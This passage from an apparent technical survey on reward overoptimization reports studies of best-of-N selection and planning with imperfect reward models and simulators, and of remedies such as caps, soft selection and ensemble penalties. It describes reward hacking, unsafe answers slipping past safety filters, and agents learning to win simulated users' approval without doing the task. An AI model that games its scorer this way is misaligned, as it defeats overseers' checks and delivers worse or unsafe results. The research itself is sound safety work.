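In their simulations, with N up to 512, errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom eventually made the true reward of the selected answer fall, no matter how closely the score correlated with the true reward. A closer correlation made the decline start later and reduced its size. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the loss by N = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30, on a true-reward scale from −1.73 to 1.73. When bad answers had noisier scores, best-of-N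 declined even in a case where the reward model's rank accuracy, how often it scores the better of two answers higher, was 83%.

These patterns also limit what pessimism can achieve. With Gaussian or Laplace errors of equal size, a higher score never implies a lower expected reward, so no rule based only on the scores can beat best-of-N on expected reward at any N. A penalty for uncertainty can help more when, as in the last row, some answers have much larger errors than others, but only if the program can identify those answers.

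### Heavy tails and the limits of a divergence penalty

An earlier result concerns training instead of search. Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually penalize its KL divergence from the base model. This is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability to the base model's. The penalty is meant to keep the new model close to the base model so that it cannot exploit the reward model much. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a model can stay close and still exploit the reward model when the errors are heavy-tailed. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, but a true reward no better than the base model's.

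An example shows how this is possible. Suppose the base model's chance of producing an answer that scores above t is 1/t³. For t = 1,000, that is one in a billion. A policy that raises the chance to one in a thousand increases the average score by at least about one point, and its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.013. For t = 1,000,000, raising the chance to one in a million increases the average score by as much, with a divergence of about 0.00003. Almost all the answers are the same as before, so the average true reward barely changes. The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it does not prove that training will find them.

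Kwa and colleagues also analyse a method closer to best-of-N, which accepts only answers that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true reward back to the base model's average. If the error's tail is light enough and the true reward has no upper limit, the expected true reward grows without limit. These results match the first and third rows of the table.

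However, heavy tails do not seem to explain the declines researchers have observed with real reward models. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model with the Starling 7B reward model and found roughly normal scores. They also searched directly for high-scoring token strings. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the Llama model would produce it with probability around e^(−1340). A policy that used this string 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.35, whereas best-of-N with N = 100 has a divergence of at most 3.6.

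They suspect instead that the errors depend on the true reward, and give an example in which such errors can do harm without heavy tails. True rewards follow a standard normal distribution. Scores are exact, except for answers with a true reward between −1 and 1, whose scores have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise averages zero at every level of true reward. Raising the score threshold from 1 to 3 lowers the expected true reward of the answers that pass from 0.74 to 0.34, because nearly all of them are then mediocre answers whose scores were raised by noise. The expected true reward never exceeds 1 at any threshold, although true rewards have no upper limit.

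### Declines measured against a gold reward model

Collecting enough human judgments to trace the whole curve is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges. This "gold" model's score counted as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then ran best-of-N with the smaller models and tracked the gold score of the winners. The gain over the base model followed

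gain = d · (α − β · d), where d = √KL and KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

with α and β depending on the reward model. They chose this form using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it at N up to 60,000.

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base model's level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Because KL grows with the logarithm of N, the gain can take many more samples to disappear. If the peak were at N = 20, the gain would disappear at about N = 10,000. In the worked example, it disappears at N = 74. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than chance.

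Gao and colleagues also point out that if the score were the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, and gold rewards were normally distributed, the expected gold reward would rise by a fixed fraction of every increase in the score. This fraction is the variance of the gold reward divided by the total variance of the score. Such noise makes the selected output worse than its score suggests, but it does not make the expected gold reward fall as the score rises. The gold score did fall in their experiments, so the errors must have had some other structure.

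In a larger replication, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured the effect of the amount of training data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and ran best-of-N up to N = 8,192. The gain at the best N rose linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. On that line, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by about 10,000. For the smallest reward model, a line in log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the diminishing returns.

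Aouad and colleagues derive the same form from a simplified model of selection. In that model, the KL budget should grow in line with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For best-of-N, this means raising N roughly in proportion to M, so doubling the data allows about twice as many candidates before extra search stops helping. The proof assumes that true rewards are normally distributed, which did not hold exactly for the four example prompts they examined.

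### How common the decline is

Most of this evidence comes from simulations or from gold models that replace the true reward. Gui and colleagues also tested real reward models on answers known to be correct or incorrect, using the public benchmark PPE. Each prompt in PPE has 32 answers from one of four language models (Llama 3 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B or GPT-4o mini). The benchmark covers five tasks with about 500 prompts each: competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro), short Python programs (MBPP+) and following precise instructions (IFEval). Thirteen reward models scored the answers, giving 65 pairings of reward model and task.

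The tail excess of a pairing is the accuracy of the four top-scoring answers minus the accuracy of all 32. A negative value means the top-scoring answers are less accurate than answers picked at random. The tail excess was negative in only six of the 65 pairings, all of them on the Python task.

| Reward model on Python programs | Rank accuracy | Tail excess (percentage points) | Best N | Accuracy lost between best N and N = 32 (percentage points) |
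|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling 7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall, the pattern usually called reward hacking. For four of the others, the best N was 1, so using the reward model to choose between even two candidates made results worse. The rank accuracies suggest a reason. All six models ranked candidates on this task about as well as chance or worse, so none was a generally good reward model that failed only at the highest scores.

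The highest-scoring wrong programs looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to be valid Python, to contain a documentation string, and to come with an explanation outside the code. This resembles the preference for style over correctness that *RM-Bench* measures, although these features may not have caused the high scores. The tail excess also depended on which language model wrote the programs. For Eurus, it was +13.0 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. For the other five reward models, its sign also changed from one language model to another. An N that is safe for a reward model on one base model's answers may therefore be unsafe on another's.

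### A cap on the number of candidates

Gui and colleagues then tested whether the tail excess could be used to decide when to cap N. They split the prompts for each pairing into two halves. If the tail excess was negative on one half, they found which of eight values of N between 1 and 32 gave the highest accuracy on that half, and capped N at that value on the other half. Otherwise, they kept N = 32. They then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

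Across all 65 pairings, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over best-of-32. The six pairings with a negative tail excess gained an average of 9.2 points and account for nearly all of the overall gain. The gains for Eurus, Starling, InternLM2 7B and Nemotron remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. For Starling, InternLM2 7B and Nemotron, the best cap over all prompts is N = 1, which amounts to not using the reward model.

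The comparison method, soft selection, draws one of the 32 candidates at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ · u), where u is the candidate's score quantile. At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and a large λ approaches best-of-32. Gui and colleagues chose λ on one half of the prompts and tested it on the other. Soft selection gained 0.68 points across all pairings and 9.2 points in the six bad ones, and was statistically indistinguishable from the cap. The cap takes less compute because it generates fewer candidates. Both methods require a set of answers with known correctness for the same task and base model.

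The tail excess on one half predicted very well whether the cap would clearly help on the other, with an AUC of 0.98 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Ordinary rank accuracy had an AUC of 0.97, and the difference was within the margin of error. A standard accuracy test on the right task would therefore have identified most of the failures here, although in theory a good reward model can still have a bad top 1%. The spread of the top scores, which can be computed without knowing which answers were correct, had an AUC of only 0.36. Best-of-Tails, another method that adapts selection to the shape of the score distribution, also works without correctness labels, but the PPE data lacked the normalised scores needed to test it.

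### Why other experiments show plainer declines

The low failure rate holds for N up to 32 and for language models from 2024. Best-of-32 picks a response from the top 1% of scores only 27% of the time. In the worked example, accuracy at N = 32 is still 59%, three points below its peak, and collapses only at larger N. Yu, Wu and Block measured declines in searches up to N = 512 with an older reward model. Their result is compatible with the audit because a weaker reward model and a larger N both make a decline more likely. Together, the two results do not establish how a strong recent reward model behaves at N = 10,000.

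A second experiment by Gui and colleagues, with larger pools, partly separates these factors. Qwen2.5 7B wrote 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems and 1,319 GSM8K problems, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models received the question and the answer in the normal format, none of the eight accuracy curves showed a statistically clear decline by N = 256. When they received the answer alone, one curve did. Accuracy with Tulu 3 8B on MATH peaked at N = 4 and had fallen 6.0 points by N = 256.

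The missing question alone did not explain that failure. The clear decline disappeared when the input returned to the normal chat format, with "[Question omitted]" in place of the question. In the failing condition, the answer had taken the place of the user's message, which may have been the cause. A reward model can thus do well on a set of answers and fail on the same answers when they are formatted differently.

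PPE includes a deliberately crude baseline that rewards verbosity. As expected, its tail excess was negative on all five tasks, and the cap brought a clear gain on three of them. The audit can therefore detect reward hacking outside code, so the absence of negative values among the learned reward models on the four non-code tasks is more convincing. Experiments with weak or artificial scorers are still useful for comparing remedies, but they provide little evidence of how often a typical user would need one.

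### When the safety filter is imperfect too

Many systems use two learned models. A safety filter first rejects candidates that look harmful, and a reward model then picks the best of the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies what happens when both models make mistakes. It defines safety hacking as the system returning an unsafe answer that passed the filter. For this to happen, the reward model must score such an answer above every safe candidate.

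The second step can turn a rare filter error into a near certainty. Suppose 1% of the base model's answers are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe answer. The system then returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500. Selection can favor unsafe answers even if they don't score higher on average. In one simulation, 39% of samples were safe and passed the filter, and 1% were unsafe and passed. The safe answers had a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors were five times as large on the unsafe ones. The rate of safety hacking rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192. When the errors were the same size for both groups, the rate fell to zero by N = 32. The last row of the earlier table shows the same effect, with noisier scores for bad answers.

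Wachi and colleagues also tested real models on 714 harmful requests. Qwen2.5 7B generated 256 responses to each, Llama Guard 3 filtered them, and a separate HarmBench classifier labeled responses as safe or unsafe. With the Beaver reward model, the share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With a Skywork reward model and the same responses and filter, it fell to 6.8%.

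At N = 256, cases where only unsafe responses passed the filter accounted for 1.6 percentage points of the total under both reward models. The difference between the models came from cases where safe and unsafe responses competed and an unsafe one won, which made up 11.7% of all cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. More search thus made the system less safe with Beaver and safer with Skywork. No one could have predicted this from the filter's error rate alone.

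They also tried a pessimistic alternative, which uses a chi-squared penalty to stay close to the filtered samples. Its rate of safety hacking has a bound that does not grow with N, but it cannot remove unsafe answers that the filter let through. With Beaver, its rate of unsafe responses stayed closer than best-of-N's to the rate for a random choice among the accepted responses. With Skywork at N = 256, it returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, more often than best-of-N, because it made less use of a reward model that ranked safe responses higher.

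## How planning exploits errors in the rollout model

The declines described so far came from wrong scores for finished answers. Errors in the rollout model can also mislead a search that looks ahead, and how serious this is depends on what the model has to predict.

### Finishing a text and predicting the world

Plain text generation, as noted earlier, has no dynamics to learn, so there is no dynamics error for a search to exploit.

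A search often estimates the value of a partial answer by having a model finish it several times and averaging the scores, so the estimate applies only to that model. If a program saves money by using a small model for these completions and a large model for the final answer, it will undervalue partial answers that take skill to finish.

If the same model completes the rollouts and writes the final answer, the estimates contain only sampling error, but selecting the highest estimate still magnifies it. Suppose 16 partial answers each lead to a correct solution 30% of the time, and the model completes each one four times. There is a 75% chance that at least one has three or more correct completions, and the search will favour it. More completions reduce this error, and a fresh batch for the chosen partial answer gives an unbiased estimate of its success rate.

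An agent that plans against a simulated user, website, game or robot scene has a harder problem, because the simulator can be wrong about what would happen and running it again may only repeat the mistake. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) gives an example from a text adventure simulated by a language model. When the agent tried dancing in a closet, the simulator replied that dancing was impossible there, but then reported that the score had gone up by ten points. The agent concluded that silly actions raise the score and tried singing next. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users tend to agree with an agent's mistakes, so an agent trained on them can learn to win their approval without doing the task.

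*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a simulator as exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that π earns more in reality and π′ earns more in the simulator. The paper proves that if policies may change in any way from one time step to the next, every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. Restricting the choice to a finite list of policies helps less than it does with reward models. For almost any finite list, some imperfect reward function never reverses a ranking, but the paper finds no such guarantee for imperfect dynamics. These theorems establish only that a reversed pair exists, not whether a search will find one or how much it would lose by doing so.

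### How errors grow over a rollout

If a simulator gets each step wrong with probability ε, independently of the other steps, a rollout of t steps has no errors with probability (1 − ε)^t. With a 5% error rate, this probability is 77% for 5 steps, 60% for 10 and 36% for 20.

Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, measured how long a language model's rollouts stay exact in three small rule-based worlds: a software team's backlog, a shared orchard and a hospital queue. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model received the written rules and predicted one state after another. None of its 24 rollouts stayed exact for 20 steps. On average, the first error came at step 1.4 in the software world, 2.0 in the hospital and 11.2 in the orchard. When the same model wrote the rules out once as a program, the program stayed exact in all 24.

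The formula is only a rough guide. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) points out that a wrong predicted state can affect later decisions, so errors at different steps may not be independent. The formula also treats every error as equally bad, but a mistake about an irrelevant detail doesn't change the ranking of plans.

Compounding errors alone can make a plan look better or worse than it is. Exploitation also requires an optimiser that favours plans whose errors make them look better. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, show this happening during training. They trained an agent in a language model's simulation of WebShop, a shopping site where it must buy an item that meets every requirement, and then replayed its actions on the real site. Of 1,024 attempts, 37 succeeded only in the simulation after 30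 training updates, and 131 did after 75 updates. The number that failed only in the simulation stayed between 8 and 12. The simulator was the same throughout, so the increase came from the agent's behaviour. In replayed attempts from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, however, more attempts failed only in the simulation (97) than succeeded only in the simulation (45).

### Plans that work only in the simulator

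The best evidence about search with a language simulator comes from the board game Diplomacy. Seven players write their orders in secret and reveal them together, so predicting the next board requires guessing the other six players' orders. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen models on 20,000 recorded steps from one board to the next and prompted two GPT-6 models without fine-tuning them.

 

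The larger Qwen model predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when given everyone's orders, but only 20.8% of the time when given one player's orders.

They then had a fixed policy, DipNet, play ten phases inside each simulator. They replayed its orders in the real game engine against opponents who responded to the real board. A game counted as a success if the player ended with at least as many supply centres as it started with. When DipNet played directly in the engine, it succeeded in 65.0% of games.

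| Simulator | Other players' orders | Success inside the simulator | Same orders in the real engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Hidden | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Hidden | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | Hidden | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| GPT-6-Luna | Hidden | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Given | 55.8% | 50.8% |

DipNet did not search for plans that scored well in the simulators, so these gaps measure the simulators' ordinary errors. The replay also caused part of the shortfall from 65.0%, because the player could not react to the real board.

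A second experiment used the simulator to choose between orders. In each movement phase, DipNet proposed up to 32 sets of orders, a Qwen3 1.7B simulator trained on 320,000 transitions predicted the board after each, and the player chose the set with the best predicted position. When the simulator was given the other players' orders, choosing among ten candidates with it brought almost as much benefit as choosing among them with the real engine. Without those orders, the predicted gain of the chosen set grew with the number of candidates, but the realised gain did not. The extra search did no clear harm, so this falls short of reward hacking in the sense of a falling true reward.

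A possible explanation comes from another of their tests, in which they changed a player's orders without changing the real next board. Qwen3 8B still predicted a different board in 59.6% of these cases when the other players' orders were hidden, compared with 29.4% when it was given them. The model may be predicting different opposing orders for each candidate, in which case a candidate can win because its predicted opponents played badly. Ni, Liu and colleagues recommend planning against a distribution over the other players' actions. Scoring every candidate against the same sampled sets of opposing orders would also remove this source of luck.

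### Lookahead that does worse than no model

In the software-team world, Schwoebel and colleagues compared planners over 12 steps. The score was the number of features shipped, minus bugs and half the technical debt. A simple rule with no lookahead scored 5.0, and random actions averaged 3.8. A planner that used the verified program to look three steps ahead scored 7.5, the same as one that used the true rules. A planner that used the language model's predictions to look two steps ahead scored 0.0.

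The score of zero does not separate false predictions from unreadable ones. When the planner could not parse the language model's reply as a state, it assumed that nothing had changed, and the experiment did not record how often this happened. The planner also looked ahead one fewer step with the language model, because each episode already took 86 seconds, compared with 0.03 for the program.

A wider comparison, which did not have this parsing problem, used conventional models that each learned from 10,000 recorded transitions. A small neural network predicted 70% of ordinary test transitions exactly, yet planning with it scored −2.6. Another learned model, with 75% accuracy, scored 5.6. A lookup table of recorded transitions predicted every ordinary test transition correctly but scored only 5.7. None of the learned models predicted any transition correctly when the quantities were ten times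 larger than usual. Accuracy on familiar states was therefore a poor predictor of how well a model would work for planning, because a planner can steer into unfamiliar states.

### What a simulated observation contributes

A language model's prediction can also help an agent for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. To separate these from the effect of accuracy, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, held the planner fixed and changed only the note it read about each candidate action. They used 1,590 decisions from ALFWorld, each with four candidates, and computed the best action exactly. Without notes, Llama 8B chose correctly 67.7% of the time, and Qwen 27B and Gemma 31B 85.3%. The table gives the change in percentage points.

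| Note about each candidate | Llama 8B | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True next observation | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |
| The model's own simulation | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Its own simulations, swapped between candidates | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| Simulation by Qwen 27B | +5.0 | as above | −1.0 |
| Simulation by Llama 8B | as above | −3.3 | −2.5 |

The models used the notes, since swapping them made their choices worse. But their own simulations gave them almost no new information. The most important fact about an action was whether it could be carried out, and Llama simulated 86% of impossible actions as if they had worked. In one case, it considered going to a garbage can where it already stood. In its simulation, it arrived and found the object it was looking for, which raised the score of this useless move from 6.82 to 7.47, above the best action's 7.34. With the true observation,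 "Nothing happens", the score fell to 5.04.

Over whole games, however, Qwen's own simulations raised its success rate on 134 games from 81.3% to 90.3%, about as much as true observations did (88.8%). Yet when Qwen followed a simulation that placed the target object somewhere new, the object was there only 32% of the time. Qwen reached 87.3% with a note that only repeated what it had last seen at each place, so most of the benefit seems to come from reminding it of what it already knew. Gemma's own simulations raised its success rate from 70.9% to 76.9%, but it reached 77.6% by taking its first choice without comparing candidates. A penalty that suppressed every inaccurate simulation might therefore remove some useful reminders too.

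### Robot steering with a faulty simulator

In most of these experiments, the simulator's errors were the model's own mistakes. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, added errors deliberately. A robot policy proposed N short sequences of movements. A physics simulator played each one forward for five control steps, and a fixed rule scored the outcome, half for safety and half for progress on the task. The robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence and then repeated the process. The scoring rule was the same for every simulator, so differences in results between simulators came from rollout errors alone. The robot and its surroundings were also simulated, but without the added errors.

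| Simulator used to choose | Tasks completed safely | Episodes with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| None (N = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate, N = 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Arm responds too weakly, N = 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly, N = 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Object positions off by about 10 cm, N = 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |

Averaged over the 60 test cases, selection with any of the three faulty simulators was no worse than no selection, but it lost much of the safety benefit. In some groups of tasks, results did get worse as N grew. On the hardest tasks near human hands, with an arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out these groups after seeing the results, so they are evidence that a decline can happen but not of how often it does. The predicted reward also fell in this group, whereas in the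 usual pattern it rises while the true reward falls.

The clearest effect of a larger N was that the robot more often chose unsafe actions that the simulator predicted to be safe. As N rose from 5 to 75, the number of these choices rose from 17 to 50 with the weak arm and from 16 to 42 with the strong arm. A safety filter that used the same simulator would have allowed all of them. With noisy object positions, the count rose from 95 to 161 even when a filter first removed every action that looked unsafe. Part of that rise may reflect harder decisions, because the count at N = 5 leaves out 268 decisions where no candidate looked safe.

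Soft selection, which chooses at random but favours high scores, helped modestly. At its best setting, it raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% with the weak arm, from 47.8% to 52.2% with the strong arm, and from 44.5% to 45.8% with noisy positions. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, and no single setting was best in all three cases. The first two results are slightly above the 49.8% for best-of-75 with an accurate simulator. If that difference is real, soft selection was partly correcting flaws in the scoring rule, which covers only the next five steps.

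### An uncertainty penalty for simulated text

MOPO, described earlier, subtracts a multiple of the dynamics model's estimated error from each simulated reward. A similar penalty for a language simulator could be based on how much several simulators disagree, but running them all takes much more compute. Looking five steps ahead for 32 candidates takes 160 predictions with one simulator and 800 with five.

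Sampling one simulator repeatedly is no substitute, because the samples also differ when the outcome is a matter of chance. Suppose two simulators both predict that a user will accept an offer with probability 50%. Their sampled replies will conflict half the time, although the simulators agree completely. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but at least one of them must be badly wrong. A penalty for epistemic uncertainty should be zero in the first case and large in the second. One way to achieve this is to average the value of many samples within each simulator, and then measure the spread of those averages:

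u(a) = standard deviation across simulators k of V̄ₖ(a),

where V̄ₖ(a) is the average value of the outcomes that simulator k predicts for action a. With a success worth 1, u is 0 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

In robotics, using the spread each network predicts around its own output takes less compute than measuring disagreement between networks. Yu, Thomas and colleagues found that it worked about as well on D4RL, and better on tasks that called for new behaviour. The nearest equivalent for a language model is the probability it gives to its own words, but that probability also drops when there are many ways to phrase the same prediction.

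Differences in wording can also distort a measure of disagreement. A word-by-word comparison would treat "the item is sold out" and "no stock remains" as different predictions, although they mean the same thing. Song and Cai avoid this by turning each prediction into a list of task steps with a status such as pending, completed or failed. They then divide the number of steps that both models predict will change by the number that at least one predicts will change. If one model predicts changes to steps A, B and C and the other to B, C and D, the agreement is 2/4. But if both predict a change to step A, one to completed and the other to failed, the measure still counts this as full agreement. Comparing the values of the predicted outcomes, as in the formula above, would detect that conflict and ignore differences that don't affect the task.

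Disagreement also cannot reveal errors that the simulators share. Schwoebel and colleagues ran 30 generated programs on test transitions, for a total of 900 program-test pairs, and found that disagreement with the majority identified every error without a false alarm. They caution that this would fail if every model misread the same ambiguous rule. The Diplomacy results support this caution. With the other orders hidden, Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-6-Sol predicted success rates of 82.8%, 82.8% and 83.6%, about twice the rate at which the same orders succeeded in the engine. The models may have disagreed about individual games, but averaging their predictions would not remove the shared overestimate. A penalty also changes the choice only if it differs between candidates. If the opponents' moves are equally hard to predict whatever the player does, every candidate receives about the same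 penalty.

No published experiment appears to apply a MOPO-style ensemble penalty to a language simulator during search. The nearest is the hybrid planner of Song and Cai, which compares a language model's prediction with that of a small network trained on real transitions. Moderate agreement raises the estimated risk of the action, and low agreement makes the agent revise its plan. The planner succeeded on 83.8% of tasks, compared with 66.8% for a language agent that replans and 76.6% for the best other hybrid. But it also uses the network to suggest actions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the disagreement check. The large-scale tests also replaced the language model with a program that imitated the behaviour of GPT-4o mini. *PlanU* (2025) stores a range of possible returns at each branch of a tree search instead of a single average. A cautious search could rank branches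 by the low end of that range, but this would penalise randomness in the environment as well as uncertainty about how the environment behaves.

Diplomacy would be a good setting for a direct test, because the game engine gives the true outcome of every candidate and plain selection is already known to overestimate the value of the candidate it picks there.

### Shorter rollouts, code and fresh observations

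A simpler safeguard is to simulate fewer steps. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), a robotics method called MBPO uses an ensemble to decide how far ahead to trust its model. In *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026), a language agent chooses how far ahead to look at each step, from zero to a fixed maximum. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* supports this approach in theory by giving a horizon within which a simulator cannot reverse rankings by more than a chosen tolerance.

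Shorter rollouts limit how much errors compound, but they don't help if the first prediction is already wrong. The Diplomacy player looked only one phase ahead when it overrated its orders, and the household agents looked only one action ahead. A short horizon can also hide the value of a plan whose benefits come late. Lu and colleagues found that errors in robot models can spike suddenly instead of growing steadily with distance from the data, so a fixed cut-off may stop some reliable rollouts and let through others that went wrong early. When only the final outcome matters, a model can sometimes skip the intermediate steps. On the prediction market Polymarket, the fine-tuned Qwen models of Ni, Liu and colleagues predicted the direction of a price over 24 hours slightly better in one forecast than in 24 hourly ones (for example, 59.0% versus 57.0%).

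Verified code prevents errors from compounding when the program is right, but someone has to know the rules. When Schwoebel and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model only recorded transitions, its programs got 43% of the test cases right. Even when the model was given written rules, accuracy fell from 100% for worlds with four interacting rules to 53% for eight and 15% for sixteen. Their checks confirm that a program runs and respects stated constraints, such as a quantity never going negative, but a program can pass them and still be wrong. The approach suits modeling inventories and schedules much better than modeling a conversation with a person.

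Fresh observations can correct a simulator's errors, whatever their cause. Five steps into a Diplomacy rollout with the other orders hidden, Qwen3 8B scored 55.4 out of 100 for placing units correctly when it built on its own predictions, and 86.5 when it received the true board before each step. An agent can also act in order to learn something. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a driving agent that is unsure about its blind spot and checks it before changing lanes. However, observing the result of an action comes too late if the action itself does the harm, as when a robot touches a person's hand or an agent buys the wrong item.

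When a program can check only some of its simulations against the real environment, its choice of which to check affects the results. During training in WebShop, Mao and colleagues limited replays on the real site to a quarter of the groups of attempts. The final success rate was 53.5% when they chose groups at random, 59.5% when they chose those where errors were most likely, and 61.0% when they chose those where a correction would most change what the agent learned. By the same logic, a search should check its leading candidates first, since an error in a plan it would reject anyway doesn't affect its choice.

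## Ensembles of reward models

When one reward model overrates an answer, another model trained for the same task may not. Averaging scores across an ensemble therefore cancels some of the errors, and the spread of the scores can be used to estimate epistemic uncertainty, much as MOPO and similar offline methods use ensembles of dynamics models. Best-of-N with an ensemble draws N answers, scores each with all K members, combines each answer's K scores into one, and returns the answer with the highest combined score.

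### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores r₁, …, r_K of an answer:

- the mean, (r₁ + … + r_K) / K
- the minimum, the lowest of the K scores
- the variance rule, mean − λ · variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty

The mean is not a pessimistic rule. If one of five members overrates an answer by 10 points, the mean rises by 2 points, which may be enough for that answer to be selected from thousands. The minimum avoids this error as long as one other member scores the answer correctly, but a single member that underrates a good answer can cause it to be rejected. The variance rule lies between the two for moderate values of λ.

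The minimum and the variance rule work only if the members' scores are comparable. Bradley-Terry training fixes only the score differences between answers to the same prompt, so one member may score every answer to a prompt three points lower than the others do. This does not affect a choice based on the mean, because every candidate loses the same amount. But the minimum would nearly always come from that member, so the ensemble would act like a single reward model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

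### One formula behind the rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They treat the reward of an answer as uncertain, with a distribution p. With an ensemble, p gives each member's score a probability of 1/K. (A Bayesian reward model could also supply p.) An imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution Q to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays a price for departing from p. The cautious value is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

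cautious value = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

To find it, let Q* be the distribution proportional to p · exp(−r/β), and let Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] be the constant that makes its probabilities sum to 1. Then log Q* = log p − r/β − log Z, and substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β · log Z.

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when Q = Q*. The minimum is therefore

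cautious value = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

When β is very large, the penalty for departing from p keeps the adversary at p, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, and the formula gives the minimum. Expanding the formula in powers of 1/β gives mean − variance/(2β) + further terms. The variance rule with λ = 1/(2β) keeps only the first two terms, and it matches the formula exactly if p is a normal distribution.

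Suppose eight of the ten reward models in an ensemble score an answer 1 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 0.6, the minimum is −1 and the variance is 0.64.

| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Exact cautious value | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 5 | −0.84 | −2.6 |

The exact value cannot fall below the lowest score, because the adversary can only reweight the members' scores. The variance rule has no such limit, and at β = 0.1 it gives a value lower than any member's score. If all ten members score a second candidate at −1.5, for example, the variance rule picks it even though every member prefers the first. The mean, the minimum and the exact formula always pick a candidate that every member prefers.

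Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, which have too few scores to estimate the further terms. With five members, even the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. Their paper is purely theoretical and ties β to the KL penalty used in training. Best-of-N has no such penalty, so a user would have to choose β another way. The paper also shows that uncertainty alone does not require caution, because a Bayesian derivation without an adversary gives β · log E_p[exp(r/β)], which raises the value of uncertain answers.

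### Best-of-N with up to 12,500 candidates

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and they trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on the labelled pairs. The models in an ensemble shared training data and differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In a second version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

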